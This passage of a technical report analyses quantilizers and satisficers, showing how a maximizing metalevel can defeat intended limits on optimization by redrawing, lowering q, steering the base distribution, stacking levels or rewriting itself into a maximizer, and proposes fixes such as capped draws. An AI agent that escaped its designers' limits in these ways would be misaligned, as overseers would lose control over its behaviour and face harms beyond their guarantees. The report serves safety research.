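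Inflation can push a quantilizer to its bound. Suppose 1% of the base distribution consists of plans with a hidden flaw that has a cost of 100, and all other plans are harmless, so the base expected cost is 1. If the ranking is unrelated to the flaw, about 1% of the top group is also flawed, and the 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost is still about 1. But if flawed plans are the easiest for the simulator to overrate, and the metalevel selects computations that return high estimates, flawed plans can fill the whole top group. The expected cost is then 100, the most the guarantee allows. A designer should therefore choose q assuming the worst possible ranking.

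### Drawing again

Now suppose the agent can inspect the plan it has drawn, think about it further, and draw again if it isn't satisfied. When it stops, it may carry out any of the plans drawn so far. It may also revise its ranking between draws, as long as q and the base distribution stay fixed and every draw is fresh. Let N be the number of draws, which can depend on what the agent finds. Then for every plan a

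P(a) ≤ E[N] · γ(a)/q

where P(a) is the probability that the agent carries out a, and E[N] is the expected number of draws. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent can carry out a only if a came up in at least one draw. So P(a) is at most the expected number of times that a comes up.
2. The agent decides whether to make draw number i before it sees the result. Whatever happened earlier, a comes up in that draw with probability at most γ(a)/q. The expected number of times that a comes up in draw i is therefore at most P(N ≥ i) · γ(a)/q.
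3. Adding this up over i = 1, 2, 3, … gives the bound, because the probabilities P(N ≥ i) add up to E[N].

So the density ratio is at most E[N]/q, and for any nonnegative harm, the expected harm is at most E[N]/q times that of the base distribution. This holds for any rules for stopping and for choosing among the draws. For an agent with q = 0.01 that makes three draws on average, the bound is 300 times the base distribution's expected harm, compared with 100 times for a single draw.

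Redrawing is much less dangerous than quantilizing each action in a series separately. In a series, the agent carries out every action it draws, and the factors of 1/q multiply. If the agent draws five times for a single choice, the ceiling is multiplied by only 5, because the agent carries out only one of the five actions.

The bound also covers a common shortcut, which is to sample N actions from the base distribution and take the best. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, this is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. Here q = 1, so the density ratio is at most N. If utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of 100 samples has an average utility of 0.990, compared with 0.995 for a 0.01-quantilizer, whose density ratio is also at most 100.

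No better bound is possible in general. If people choose a particular plan one time in a thousand, an agent that draws from the base distribution until that plan comes up needs 1,000 draws on average. It carries out the plan every time, so its density ratio is exactly 1,000.

A low average number of draws can still leave a high ceiling in some decisions, though. Suppose an agent makes one draw in 99 decisions out of 100 and 1,000 draws in the remaining one. It makes about 11 draws on average, but the ceiling in that one decision is 1,000/q. If that is also the decision in which a bad plan would do the most damage, the average is badly misleading. This combination is likely, since a metalevel that weighs the benefits of thinking against the computation it uses allots the most draws when the most is at stake. The designer therefore has to apply the bound to each kind of situation separately.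 The single-draw guarantee doesn't have this problem, because its ceiling is 1/q in every situation.

### Letting the metalevel change the settings

A quantilizer's estimated utility never falls when q gets smaller, because a smaller q keeps only the higher-ranked plans. A metalevel that chooses q to maximize estimated utility will therefore make q as small as it can. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the quantilizer's risk setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure".

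A simple example reproduces the failure. Suppose estimated utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the base distribution, and the estimates are correct except in the top millionth of the distribution, where true utility is 1,000 lower than estimated. Averaged over the top fraction q of the distribution, estimated utility is then 1 − q/2, and true utility is 1 − q/2 − 0.001/q.

| q | Estimated utility | True utility |
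|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.748 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | about 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | −9.0 |

Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the agent's true utility. Lowering q further reduces it, slowly and then steeply, while the agent's estimate keeps rising. The agent therefore can't tell from its own estimates when to stop lowering q.

Control over the base distribution is at least as dangerous. If the metalevel replaces the trusted distribution, the 1/q bound is no longer relative to a distribution the designer trusts. Carey restates a theorem of Taylor's that makes this precise. If an agent gives any probability to an action that never occurs in the human demonstrations, there is no lower bound on its true performance, because the demonstrations contain no evidence of how bad that action might be. Carey adds that this also affects methods that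 maximize a weighted sum of reward and closeness to the demonstrations. When there is a continuum of actions, each action has probability zero in the demonstrations, so a method that settles on one of them loses the guarantee.

A metalevel can change the base distribution just by deciding where to look for plans, even if no one gave it the power to change that distribution. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows how an optimal searcher makes this decision. The searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes with unknown, independent rewards. She pays a fee for each box she opens and keeps only the best reward. The optimal rule assigns each box a reservation price, which is the sure reward that, if she already had it, would leave her indifferent between stopping and opening the box. She opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops when her best reward so far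 exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two cheaper ways of making a product and will use at most one:

- The alpha process saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing it costs 15 and takes one period.
- The omega process saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Developing it costs 20 and takes two periods.

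At an interest rate of 10% per period, the department should develop omega first, because this has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. This is true even though alpha is worth more on its own (55.5, against 19.7 for omega) and is cheaper, quicker and less risky. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) attributes the order to the information the risky option provides about what to do next. Weitzman notes that a reservation price doesn't depend on how the rewards below it are distributed. A box with terrible low outcomes can therefore still come first, since a bad result matters little to a searcher who can discard it.

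Suppose people in this line of work use something like omega only one time in a thousand. The optimal searcher uses omega whenever it turns out to save 240, which happens one time in five. The density ratio is therefore 0.2/0.001 = 200, although the searcher examines fewer than two options on average. If it had drawn its options from the base distribution, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8. The bound E[N]/q doesn't apply here because the metalevel chooses which source to examine first, and so replaces the base distribution with its own.

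### An aspiration level that follows the price of thinking

A metalevel that sets the aspiration level can look like Simon's satisficer and still optimize hard. Suppose all the plans come from the base distribution, with utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each draw costs c. This is Pandora's problem with identical boxes. The optimal rule in that case was already well known when Weitzman wrote: continue until a reward exceeds the reservation price z, which is the same for every box. Leaving out delays, z satisfies

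c = ∫ (x − z) dF(x), taken from z upwards

where F is the distribution of rewards. The right-hand side is the expected gain from one more draw for an agent that already holds z. With utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gain is (1 − z)²/2, so

z = 1 − √(2c)

The agent sets its aspiration level at z and accepts the first plan that meets it. Each draw meets the level with probability 1 − z, so the agent expects to make 1/(1 − z) draws. The accepted plan is a random draw from the top fraction 1 − z of the base distribution, so the density ratio is also 1/(1 − z).

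| Cost per draw | Aspiration level | Expected draws, and density ratio | Average utility of the plan | Expected total cost of drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

In each row the agent behaves exactly like a quantilizer, with q equal to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002. These fractions follow from the penalty for each draw rather than from a designer's choice, and each time the penalty falls by a factor of 100, the density ratio rises by a factor of 10. Suppose a harmful plan has a base probability of one in 10,000, and an error in the utility function scores it above 0.998. The agent carries it out one time in 2,000 at the highest penalty in the table, and one time in 20 at the lowest.

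The last column shows that the amount such an agent spends on thinking could mislead anyone monitoring it. The total falls from 0.1 to 0.001 while optimization becomes 100 times as strong. A budget of 0.1 per decision would just cover the expected total in the first row and would hardly ever restrict the agent in the last one.

Higher stakes have the same effect as cheaper thinking. If the best plan is worth S instead of 1, the density ratio is √(S/(2c)). If each draw costs 50 cents, the ratio is 100 with $10,000 at stake and 1,000 with $1,000,000 at stake.

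Searching like this doesn't take much sophistication. Weitzman points out that the reservation price depends only on the gain from opening one more box and then stopping, so the agent never has to plan further ahead. The agent also doesn't always have to know beforehand how good the plans are likely to be. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal under many rules for learning about the options during the search.

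Hay and colleagues' argument for limiting deliberation does give a ceiling here. No plan is worth more than 1, so the expected number of draws is at most 1/c. For c = 0.02 the ceiling is 50 draws, ten times what the agent makes. But the ceiling also rises as c falls, so the designer still doesn't know in advance how strong the agent will be.

### A quantilizer that makes no difference

A designer might try to keep this agent mild by having a quantilizer supply the plans. The quantilizer draws each proposal at random from the top tenth of the base distribution (q = 0.1), and the metalevel either accepts one or requests another. A single proposal has a density ratio of at most 10 relative to the base distribution.

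Let each draw from the base distribution cost 0.00002. An agent that searches the base distribution directly has

1 − z = √(2 · 0.00002) = 0.0063

and a density ratio of about 158. Proposals from the quantilizer are more expensive. A simple quantilizer that knows where the top tenth begins can draw from the base distribution until it finds a plan in that tenth. This takes ten draws on average, so a proposal costs 0.0002. Its utility lies between 0.9 and 1, and the expected gain from one more proposal is 5 · (1 − z)². Setting this equal to the price gives

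5 · (1 − z)² = 0.0002, so 1 − z = 0.0063

which is the same aspiration level as before. The agent now asks for 0.1/0.0063 = 15.8 proposals on average. Its density ratio is 15.8 × 10, or about 158 again.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the even spread of utilities. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q multiplies both the chance of finding a plan above z and the thinking penalty per proposal by 1/q, so the two factors cancel in the equation for z. The result is the same whenever the aspiration level for direct search lies inside the quantilizer's top fraction, which it does if the penalty is small enough. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, however, direct search gives a ratio of 5, while the 0.1-quantilizer's first proposal is always good enough to accept, which gives a ratio of 10.

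The problem gets worse if the designer trains a model to imitate the quantilizer, so that a proposal takes no more computation than an ordinary draw. Then 5 · (1 − z)² = 0.00002 and 1 − z = 0.002. The agent draws 50 proposals, and the density ratio is 50 × 10 = 500. The quantilizer was meant to limit optimization, but it has made the agent about three times as strong as it would have been without one, because good proposals now take so little computation.

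In all of these variants, the quantilizer works as designed. Each proposal stays within its bound of 10, and E[N]/q correctly gives the strength of the whole agent. The quantilizer fails to make the agent mild because it doesn't control the number of proposals.

### Expensive computation and diminishing returns

One might reply that penalties on computation as small as 0.000002 are unrealistic. On this view, evaluating a plan properly takes substantial computation and the returns diminish, so a sensible metalevel will stop early without special precautions.

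Ortega and colleagues found diminishing returns when they simulated an agent that draws policies at random from a prior distribution until one is good enough. A single parameter set how demanding the agent was. The agent drew from a million policies, with utilities equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. As it became more demanding, it inspected more policies, and each further increase in effort added less utility.

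But the agent in the earlier table also has diminishing returns. Going from 5 draws to 50 adds 0.09 to its utility, and going from 50 to 500 adds only 0.009. It makes the extra draws anyway because the penalty per draw has fallen even further. Callaway and colleagues also point out that looking one step ahead is optimal when computation has diminishing returns, so this condition makes the optimal search easier to carry out.

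How quickly the density ratio grows depends on how utilities are distributed among the best plans. The optimal stopping rule gives these expected numbers of draws:

| Distribution of utilities | c = 0.02 | c = 0.0002 | c = 0.000002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the plans tied at 1, the rest spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 3.7 | 5 | 5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Squares of evenly spread numbers, as in Ortega and colleagues' simulation | 7 | 70 | 707 |
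| Exponential with a mean of 1, so without an upper limit | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Returns diminish in all four rows, but the number of draws has a ceiling only in the top row. There the agent can find a plan that nothing can improve on, just as Simon's chess player can find a certain win. The ceiling depends on the best plans being tied. If the agent can tell them apart, so that the top fifth is spread evenly between 0.999 and 1, it makes 35 draws instead of 5 when the penalty per draw is lowest. An agent that estimates probabilities of success can usually tell plans apart in this way.

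The point about price is stronger, since an agent really is mild if every evaluation is expensive. If utilities are spread evenly, the density ratio stays at or below 10 when each evaluation costs at least 0.5% of the difference between the best and worst plans. If that difference is $10,000, this is $50 per evaluation. Deadlines can also limit the density ratio. In Callaway and colleagues' tornado problem, the manager has time for at most 96 simulations. If each one tested a new evacuation plan drawn from a trusted distribution, the density ratio couldn't exceed 96.

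Other evaluations take almost no computation. Callaway and colleagues mention that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second, while Kasparov played almost as well by examining about three. Chess positions are easier to score than plans for painting a car, but a learned model that predicts how plans turn out could make plans quick to evaluate too.

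Some reasons to stop thinking remain even as hardware improves. Weitzman remarks in a footnote that his discount factor can also represent the chance that investigating an option causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and destroys the rewards. Suppose each draw carries a 0.02% risk of such an accident and has no other drawback. If utilities are evenly spread, the agent stops after about 50 draws, as it would if each draw reduced its utility by 0.0002. But its total risk of an accident is then about 1% per decision, and making each draw safer would make the agent less mild.

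The reply is therefore correct about some agents at some levels of resource use per evaluation. A designer can calculate the density ratio for a given kind of decision by estimating the resources each evaluation uses, the amount at stake and the spread of utilities near the top. The designer has to redo the estimate whenever evaluations start to use fewer resources or the agent starts to make bigger decisions.

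## Limiting optimization in the choice of thoughts

A quantilizer sets no firm limit on optimization if a maximizing metalevel decides how many plans to draw or where to draw them from. A designer can restore a limit by fixing the aspiration level, quantilizing the choice of computations too, penalizing the agent for the information it uses, or capping the number of plans the whole system may draw.

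The bounds and numerical examples are again original to this report unless a source is named. They assume that the base distribution γ is trusted and that thinking has no outside effects. The agent carries out one plan, except where the text mentions several actions.

### An aspiration level that stays put

The earlier satisficer became a strong optimizer because its metalevel raised the aspiration level whenever drawing plans came to require less computation. The simplest repair is to fix the aspiration level so that the metalevel can't change it. If utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the level is fixed at 0.98, the agent draws 50 plans on average and its density ratio is 50. Both numbers stay the same even if each draw comes to require a hundredth of the computation.

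The agent may lower the level during a search, but not raise it. If a fraction p of the base distribution meets the starting level, each draw is accepted with probability at least p, so the expected number of draws is at most 1/p. Simon's searcher doesn't meet this condition, because it also raises its level when satisfactory options are easy to find.

However, the designer sets a utility level, so the density ratio depends on the task. On a harder task, where only one plan in a million reaches 0.98, the same level gives a ratio of a million. The designer has to know how utilities are distributed on each kind of task, or the agent will optimize as hard as the task requires. The argument also fails if the agent constructs plans by search instead of drawing them from the base distribution, since the first plan it finds above the level may be one people would almost never choose.

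*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents a planner that pursues aspirations over many steps. The user picks several quantities to track, such as the number of apples and oranges bought and the money spent, and gives the agent a set of acceptable expected totals. If the user wants ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, the set contains every combination in which apples and oranges add up to 10 and spending is at most 10 euros. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score.

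The planner works with a model of the environment that has finitely many states and never returns to a state it has left. With d quantities, it starts from d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals form the corners of a region that the agent can certainly reach. At each step it then does the following:

1. It picks one candidate action freely, and further candidates that lie in the direction of each corner.
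2. It gives each candidate its own aspiration, by shifting and shrinking the current one until it is reachable after that action.
3. It mixes the candidates at random so that the expected total stays acceptable, with as much probability as possible on the freely chosen one.
4. It acts, sees what happens and carries an adjusted aspiration into the next state.

A simplified case with one quantity shows why the mixing works. The agent wants an expected total of 5. It can reach totals from 0 to 4 after one candidate action, and from 6 to 10 after another. It aims for 4 after the first and 6 after the second, and chooses between the two actions with equal probability, so the expected total is 5.

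This planner has hardly any metalevel choices to make. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions in the model, and each later step takes time proportional to the number of actions. The agent never evaluates whether another computation would be worthwhile, so faster hardware gives it no reason to compute more.

The guarantee covers expected totals, which makes it much weaker than a limit on the density ratio. An expected total of one pink car allows a policy that always paints one car. It also allows a policy that paints a thousand cars one time in a thousand and otherwise none, if the model contains such a policy. The free choice in step 1 can also bring optimization back, because Dima and colleagues allow any procedure there. They intend it for safety criteria that favour conservative behaviour, but a designer could also use it to maximize something.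 They also mention that a high-level planner might maximize some overall objective and hand out aspirations as subtasks, in which case the choice of subtasks would not be mild even though each subtask is.

Some recent proposals change the utility function instead of the search. GreaterWrong lists a December 2025 research agenda by Roland Pihlakas for training AI systems with concave utility functions, in which each further gain counts for less. In a discussion thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, a proponent of risk-averse AI recommends diminishing marginal utility and notes that it is compatible with expected utility maximization. For the choice of thoughts, this compatibility is a drawback. Suppose pay-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and utility is the square root of the pay-off. An agent that sets its own aspiration level makes about 36 draws when each draw subtracts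 0.0002 from its utility, and about 354 when each subtracts 0.000002. Without the square root, it would make 50 and 500. The concave function reduces the number of draws, but that number still grows about tenfold each time the subtracted amount falls a hundredfold.

### Quantilizing over computations

A quantilizer that chooses computations needs a base distribution over them, such as the checks an experienced analyst would make next. It ranks the computations by estimated value and draws one from the top fraction q.

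If the computations only rank the plans and a quantilizer makes the final draw, mild thinking does not improve the guarantee, which already holds for any ranking. But it can make the ranking more trustworthy. Suppose the analyst would choose a misleading computation one time in 10,000, whatever has happened so far. A metalevel that always runs the computation with the highest estimated value might choose a misleading one every time, but a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in 1,000. Over 50 computations, the quantilizer's chance of running at least one misleading computation is therefore at most 5%, compared with 0.5% for the analyst.

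The factor stays at 10 in this case because a single misleading computation is enough to cause the harm, so the risks from the individual steps add up. If the harm requires several particular computations in a row, the factors multiply, as they do for a series of actions.

Mild thinking can also be slow. Suppose one computation would settle the decision, and the analyst would pick it one time in 1,000. A maximizer that always ranks that computation first runs it immediately. A 0.1-quantilizer with the same ranking picks it at most one time in 100, so it needs at least 100 computations on average to reach it.

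We have little practical experience with limiting optimization in the choice of thoughts. The proponent of risk-averse AI in the Forethought thread calls training a quantilizer "an open problem". A quantilizer over thoughts also needs a trusted distribution of thoughts, which is probably harder to collect than one of actions because people leave records of what they did more often than of what they considered.

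### How mild levels add up to a strong optimizer

Ranking computations itself takes computation, so a designer might also quantilize the choice of how to rank them, and then the choice above that. If the higher levels decide where the lower levels look for plans, the density ratios of the levels multiply.

Take an agent that paints cars and has three levels. The top level chooses which kind of workshop to imitate. The middle level chooses one of that workshop's methods, and the lowest level chooses a plan that uses the method. Write w, m and a for the three choices. If trusted people made all of them, a given combination would come up with probability

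γ(w, m, a) = γ(w) · γ(m | w) · γ(a | w, m)

A quantilizer at each level can raise each of the three factors by at most 1/q. The agent's probability P for the combination therefore satisfies

P(w, m, a) ≤ γ(w, m, a)/q³

Adding this up over all workshops and methods gives P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q³. With q = 0.1 at every level, the ceiling is 1,000.

The agent can reach this ceiling. Suppose a dangerous plan comes from one workshop in ten, and that workshop uses the necessary method one time in ten and then follows the plan one time in ten. People would carry out the plan one time in 1,000. If each level ranks the choice that leads to the plan highest, the agent carries it out every time. An inspector who checked the levels separately would find a density ratio of 10 at each and might approve all three.

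*Recursive Quantilizers II*, a forum post on how an AI system could learn human norms, describes a design with endless levels of this kind. Humans supply an initial safe distribution over question-answering systems and an initial scoring method, and a quantilizer selects from that distribution. The selected systems then propose a better safe distribution and a better scoring method for the next round. This repeats until another round would change nothing.

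The post itself raises the problem of accumulating risk. If the safe distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round of quantilization limits the risk to c/q, and each further round divides that limit by q again. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, the limit is one in 1,000 after three rounds. After six it is 1, which rules out nothing. If every round uses the same ranking and starts from the previous round's output, three rounds are exactly equivalent to sampling from the top thousandth, and endless rounds amount to maximization.

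*Recursive Quantilizers II* suggests that each round might get so much better at recognizing catastrophes that the risks added by successive rounds shrink quickly and have a negligible sum. But according to the post, it is unclear how to show that they would shrink enough. The post also describes a danger of selecting too mildly, since mild selection leaves a lot to chance. A badly chosen scoring method in one round selects bad systems, which then supply the distribution or the scoring method for later rounds, and nothing in the design reliably corrects the error.

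### A budget that shrinks from level to level

A designer could limit the total optimization across levels without relying on the agent's judgement to improve. The designer can measure each level's strength in bits, where b bits correspond to a density ratio of 2^b. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, for example, has a strength of about 3.3 bits. Because ratios multiply from level to level, bits add, so the designer can give each level a share of a fixed total.

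For example, the choice of plan gets 4 bits, the level above it 2, the next one 1, and so on, halving each time. The quantilizers then have q = 1/16, 1/4, 1/2, 0.71, 0.84 and so on. However many levels there are, the shares never add up to more than

4 + 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 8 bits

and the density ratio of the whole agent is at most 2^8 = 256. After ten levels, all the remaining ones together have less than a hundredth of a bit, which could raise a probability by about half a percent. A designer can cut the series off there without much effect.

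The shares must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If level k gets 4/k bits, the sum grows without limit. The first thousand levels get about 30 bits in total, which allows a density ratio of about a billion.

The budget lowers performance, because bits used to choose thoughts are no longer available for choosing plans. With utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single quantilizer with all 8 bits has an average utility of 0.998. With 4 bits it has 0.969, and the agent makes up the difference only if its higher levels steer it towards better plans. The higher levels also hardly select at all, so their base distributions must already be good. The worry about drifting scoring methods still applies here.

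Game theorists have used a shrinking budget to describe people. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, model players who reason about each other's reasoning. A player's resources at depth k are

β · g^k

where β is what the player starts with and g is a number from 0 to 1. When g is below 1, the resources eventually run so low that the player can no longer tell the pay-offs apart and falls back on a default choice. The chain of reasoning about reasoning ends there. Fitted to experiments on market entry, number guessing, bargaining and a game of repeated trust, the model predicted held-out results better overall than four alternatives. Its closest rival, which allows errors but assumes that everyone reasons equally well, did better on number guessing. These results support the model as an account of human play and say nothing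 about safety.

One of their examples shows the danger of giving the deeper levels too few resources. A player asks for a percentage of a pie, and a "fairness calculator" rejects any request above 50. With unlimited resources at both levels, the player asks for 49. With unlimited resources for comparing requests but none for predicting the calculator, the player asks for the whole pie and gets nothing. A budget that shrinks too fast can produce an agent that optimizes hard at the lowest level without considering the consequences.

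### Paying for information

The resources β in that model come from an information cost that Ortega and colleagues also use. Their agent weighs expected utility against how far its choice moves away from the base distribution. In the notation used here, it chooses the probabilities P that maximize

Σ P(a) · U(a) − (1/α) · Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/γ(a))

The second sum is the average logarithm of the factor by which the agent multiplies each plan's probability. The parameter α sets how much weight utility gets relative to information. When α is 0, the agent follows the base distribution, and as α grows without limit, the agent becomes a maximizer.

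The best choice has a simple form:

P*(a) = γ(a) · exp(α · U(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ γ(a) · exp(α · U(a))

To see why, solve this equation for U(a) and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes

(1/α) · ln Z − (1/α) · Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/P*(a))

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's choice. The sum in the second term is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so P* is the best the agent can do.

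The logarithm comes from a model of search. An agent draws at random until it hits a target that has probability p, which takes 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the cost of such a search to vary continuously with p, to fall as p rises, and to add up when the agent narrows the search in stages. Only one kind of function fits:

cost = −(1/α) · ln p = (1/α) · ln E[N]

where E[N] is the expected number of draws. Going from 5 draws to 50 therefore costs this agent as much as going from 50 to 500.

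The agent can follow the rule without examining every plan. It draws a plan from the base distribution and accepts it with probability exp(α · (U(a) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility any plan can have. If it rejects the plan, it draws again. The search effort, measured as the expected number of draws, is exp(α · U*)/Z. This equals the density ratio for a plan with utility U*, which is the factor by which the rule raises that plan's probability.

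If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1 and the density ratio is at most exp(α). This limit holds for any estimates in that range, even if the metalevel chooses computations that inflate them. But the designer has to enforce the range, because if the metalevel can push one estimate up to 10, the limit rises to exp(10α). Developers who train language models on human feedback often use a penalty of the same form, which sets no such limit if the reward has no fixed range.

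For a ceiling of 100, the designer sets α = ln 100, or about 4.6. With utilities spread evenly, the average utility is then

1/(1 − exp(−α)) − 1/α = 0.79

compared with 0.995 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The agent does so much worse mainly because it uses very little of its allowance. Its actual density ratio is only 4.65. The ceiling of 100 is for a different situation, in which nearly every plan is worth 0 and a very rare one is worth 1. The rule is also somewhat less efficient at the same actual strength, because it still gives mediocre plans some probability. A quantilizer with a ratio of 4.65 would have an average utility of 0.89.

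A designer who is sure that utilities are evenly spread could set α to 100. The actual density ratio would then be 100 and the average utility 0.99. But if the metalevel's final estimates were 1 for one plan and 0 for all the others, the agent would almost certainly choose that plan, even if people would choose it only one time in a trillion. A quantilizer doesn't have this weakness because it uses only the order of the estimates.

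The designer also must not derive α from the real price of computing. If computing costs half as much and α doubles as a result, the ceiling rises from 100 to 100², or 10,000.

The rule can be combined with a budget that shrinks at each level. If the values compared at each level differ by at most 1, level k, with resources β · g^k, has a density ratio of at most exp(β · g^k), and the ratio for all levels together is at most exp(β/(1 − g)). With β = 4 and g = 1/2, this bound is exp(8), or about 3,000.

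### One cap for the whole system

All these designs put a limit inside the agent's reasoning. The alternative is to let the agent reason as it likes and limit the plans it can choose from. The machine gives the agent access to a sampler that returns at most N plans from the base distribution. The agent may carry out any plan it has drawn.

If q = 1 and the number of draws is fixed at N, the E[N]/q bound caps the density ratio at N, however the agent chose its thoughts. The cap holds even if the metalevel maximizes the value of computation, inflates its estimates or adds as many levels of metareasoning as it has time for. No level needs its own check, because the agent can only choose a plan that the sampler returned. Fixing the number of draws also caps the ratio in every decision, which limiting only the average number would not do.

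At the same ceiling, an agent with a cap does almost as well as a quantilizer.

| Design | What it limits | Average utility at a ceiling of 100 | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed aspiration level | Expected draws, if the spread of utilities is known | 0.995 | The level, for each kind of task |
| Quantilizing at every level | Each level's density ratio, and the total if the budget is finite | Up to 0.995 | A base distribution and a share of the bits for each level |
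| Information cost | The density ratio, if estimates stay between 0 and 1 | 0.79 | The exchange rate α |
| Cap on draws | The density ratio, for any metareasoning | 0.990 | The number N |

The utilities in the table are calculated for an even spread. Quantilizing at every level does best when all levels rank by the same utility.

The cap holds only if the agent carries out plans exactly as the sampler returned them. If the agent may join the first half of one plan to the second half of another, 100 draws give it 10,000 combinations, and the density ratio can reach 10,000 if the halves are independent in the base distribution. The agent must also be unable to steer the sampler, because an agent that can ask for "plans that a reckless contractor would propose" is choosing its own base distribution.

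The machine should count draws rather than seconds, because a time limit that allows 100 draws today would allow 10,000 on hardware a hundred times faster.

The total number of draws is the wrong measure of optimization when the agent takes several actions in a row. If 100 draws are spread evenly over ten actions, each action gets ten draws, and a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. The machine should instead add up the bits used for each action. Choosing an action from two draws uses one bit, so ten actions use ten bits, and a sequence can become at most 1,024 times as likely. A designer can avoid the problem by having the sampler return plans for the whole task.

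The condition that thinking has no other effects is the hardest to meet. The cap only limits which plan the agent carries out, so it does not protect against harm done by the computations themselves.

Even when all the conditions hold, the agent will usually fail at tasks that need an unusual idea. If people would think of the only workable plan one time in 10,000, an agent with 100 draws finds it about 1% of the time. Every design with a ceiling of 100 has this limitation, because a bound on the density ratio limits the probability of good rare plans in the same way as harmful ones. The only way to improve the odds without raising the ceiling is to use a base distribution in which the good plan is less rare.

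An agent limited only by a cap also uses its whole allowance on easy tasks. The designer can add a fixed aspiration level, so that the agent stops at the first plan with a utility above, say, 0.8. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent considers about five plans on average. The aspiration level keeps optimization mild in ordinary decisions, and the cap stops the search when the designer has underestimated how hard a task is.

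### Choosing the limit

Each design has a parameter that limits optimization, and someone has to choose it. If an agent chooses its own limit by maximizing estimated utility, it will pick the loosest one available. If it chooses mildly instead, it needs another parameter for how mildly to choose, which restarts the regress. *Recursive Quantilizers II* leaves this unresolved, treating the degree of optimization as an input that humans might keep fixed or that the design might request from another question-answering system. GreaterWrong lists a stable mildness parameter among the things a satisfactory theory should provide.

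The designer can fix the parameter. This stops the regress in the same way as a top level that uses a small, fixed amount of computation, since the agent only has to compare a counter with a number. It also leaves the agent some freedom. If the designer sets a maximum of 100 draws, the agent may use any method to choose a smaller number for a particular decision, and the maximum still holds.

The regress threatens the claim that a choice is optimal, but the safety argument doesn't require the designer to choose the best N. This answers the objection that the designer now faces the regress, because choosing the best N takes thought and so does deciding how much thought to give it. A designer who stops deliberating too early may pick a ceiling that wastes some utility, but the guarantee for that ceiling is still correct.

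A more serious objection is that designers optimize too. If a company tries different values of N and keeps the one with the best measured results, it does the optimizing that the agent was not allowed to do. Ten doublings, each of which improves the score a little, raise a cap of 100 to 102,400. With evenly spread utilities, this raises the average from 0.990 to 0.99999 and the ceiling on expected harm about a thousandfold.

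The designer therefore has to work from the harm side:

N ≤ (acceptable probability of disaster per decision) / (probability of disaster under the base distribution)

If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, and the designer accepts a risk of one in 10,000, N can be 100. This calculation doesn't use an estimate of utility, so there is no score to push up. But the risk grows with the number of decisions, and an agent that makes 1,000 such decisions a year could have up to a 10% chance of at least one disaster that year.

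The calculation requires the designer to know how often the base distribution leads to disaster. If n independent trials produce no disaster, a standard statistical rule lets the designer conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a disaster. With 3,000 such trials, the designer can establish only a rate of one in 1,000, and a cap of 100 draws then allows a 10% chance of disaster in a single decision. Keeping the risk at one in 10,000 on that evidence would require N to be 0.1, so the designer can't justify even a single draw.

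## Checking that the limits survive self-modification, subprocesses and tool use

A cap on draws limits an agent only as long as the agent keeps to it, does its own optimizing, and leaves the world alone while it thinks. A capable agent can break any of these conditions without breaking a rule, so the designer has three questions to answer:

- Would the agent replace its way of choosing with a stronger one?
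- Does one of its computations start a strong optimizer?
- Do its computations change the world before it has chosen a plan?

The calculations and numerical examples are original to this report unless a source is named.

### Would the agent replace its own way of choosing?

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its target. His satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. The argument rests on an inequality:

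E[U, if an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if the agent satisfices U instead]

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self. If the satisficer can edit its own code, this may be easier than following the plan itself.

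In some cases a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Armstrong credits a reader, BruceyB, with the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show whose target is nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects 0.5 · 8 + 0.5 · 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would turn down the nine and get ten, so she would expect 0.5 · 8 + 0.5 · 10 = 9. This meets her target, so she rewrites herself before the toss.

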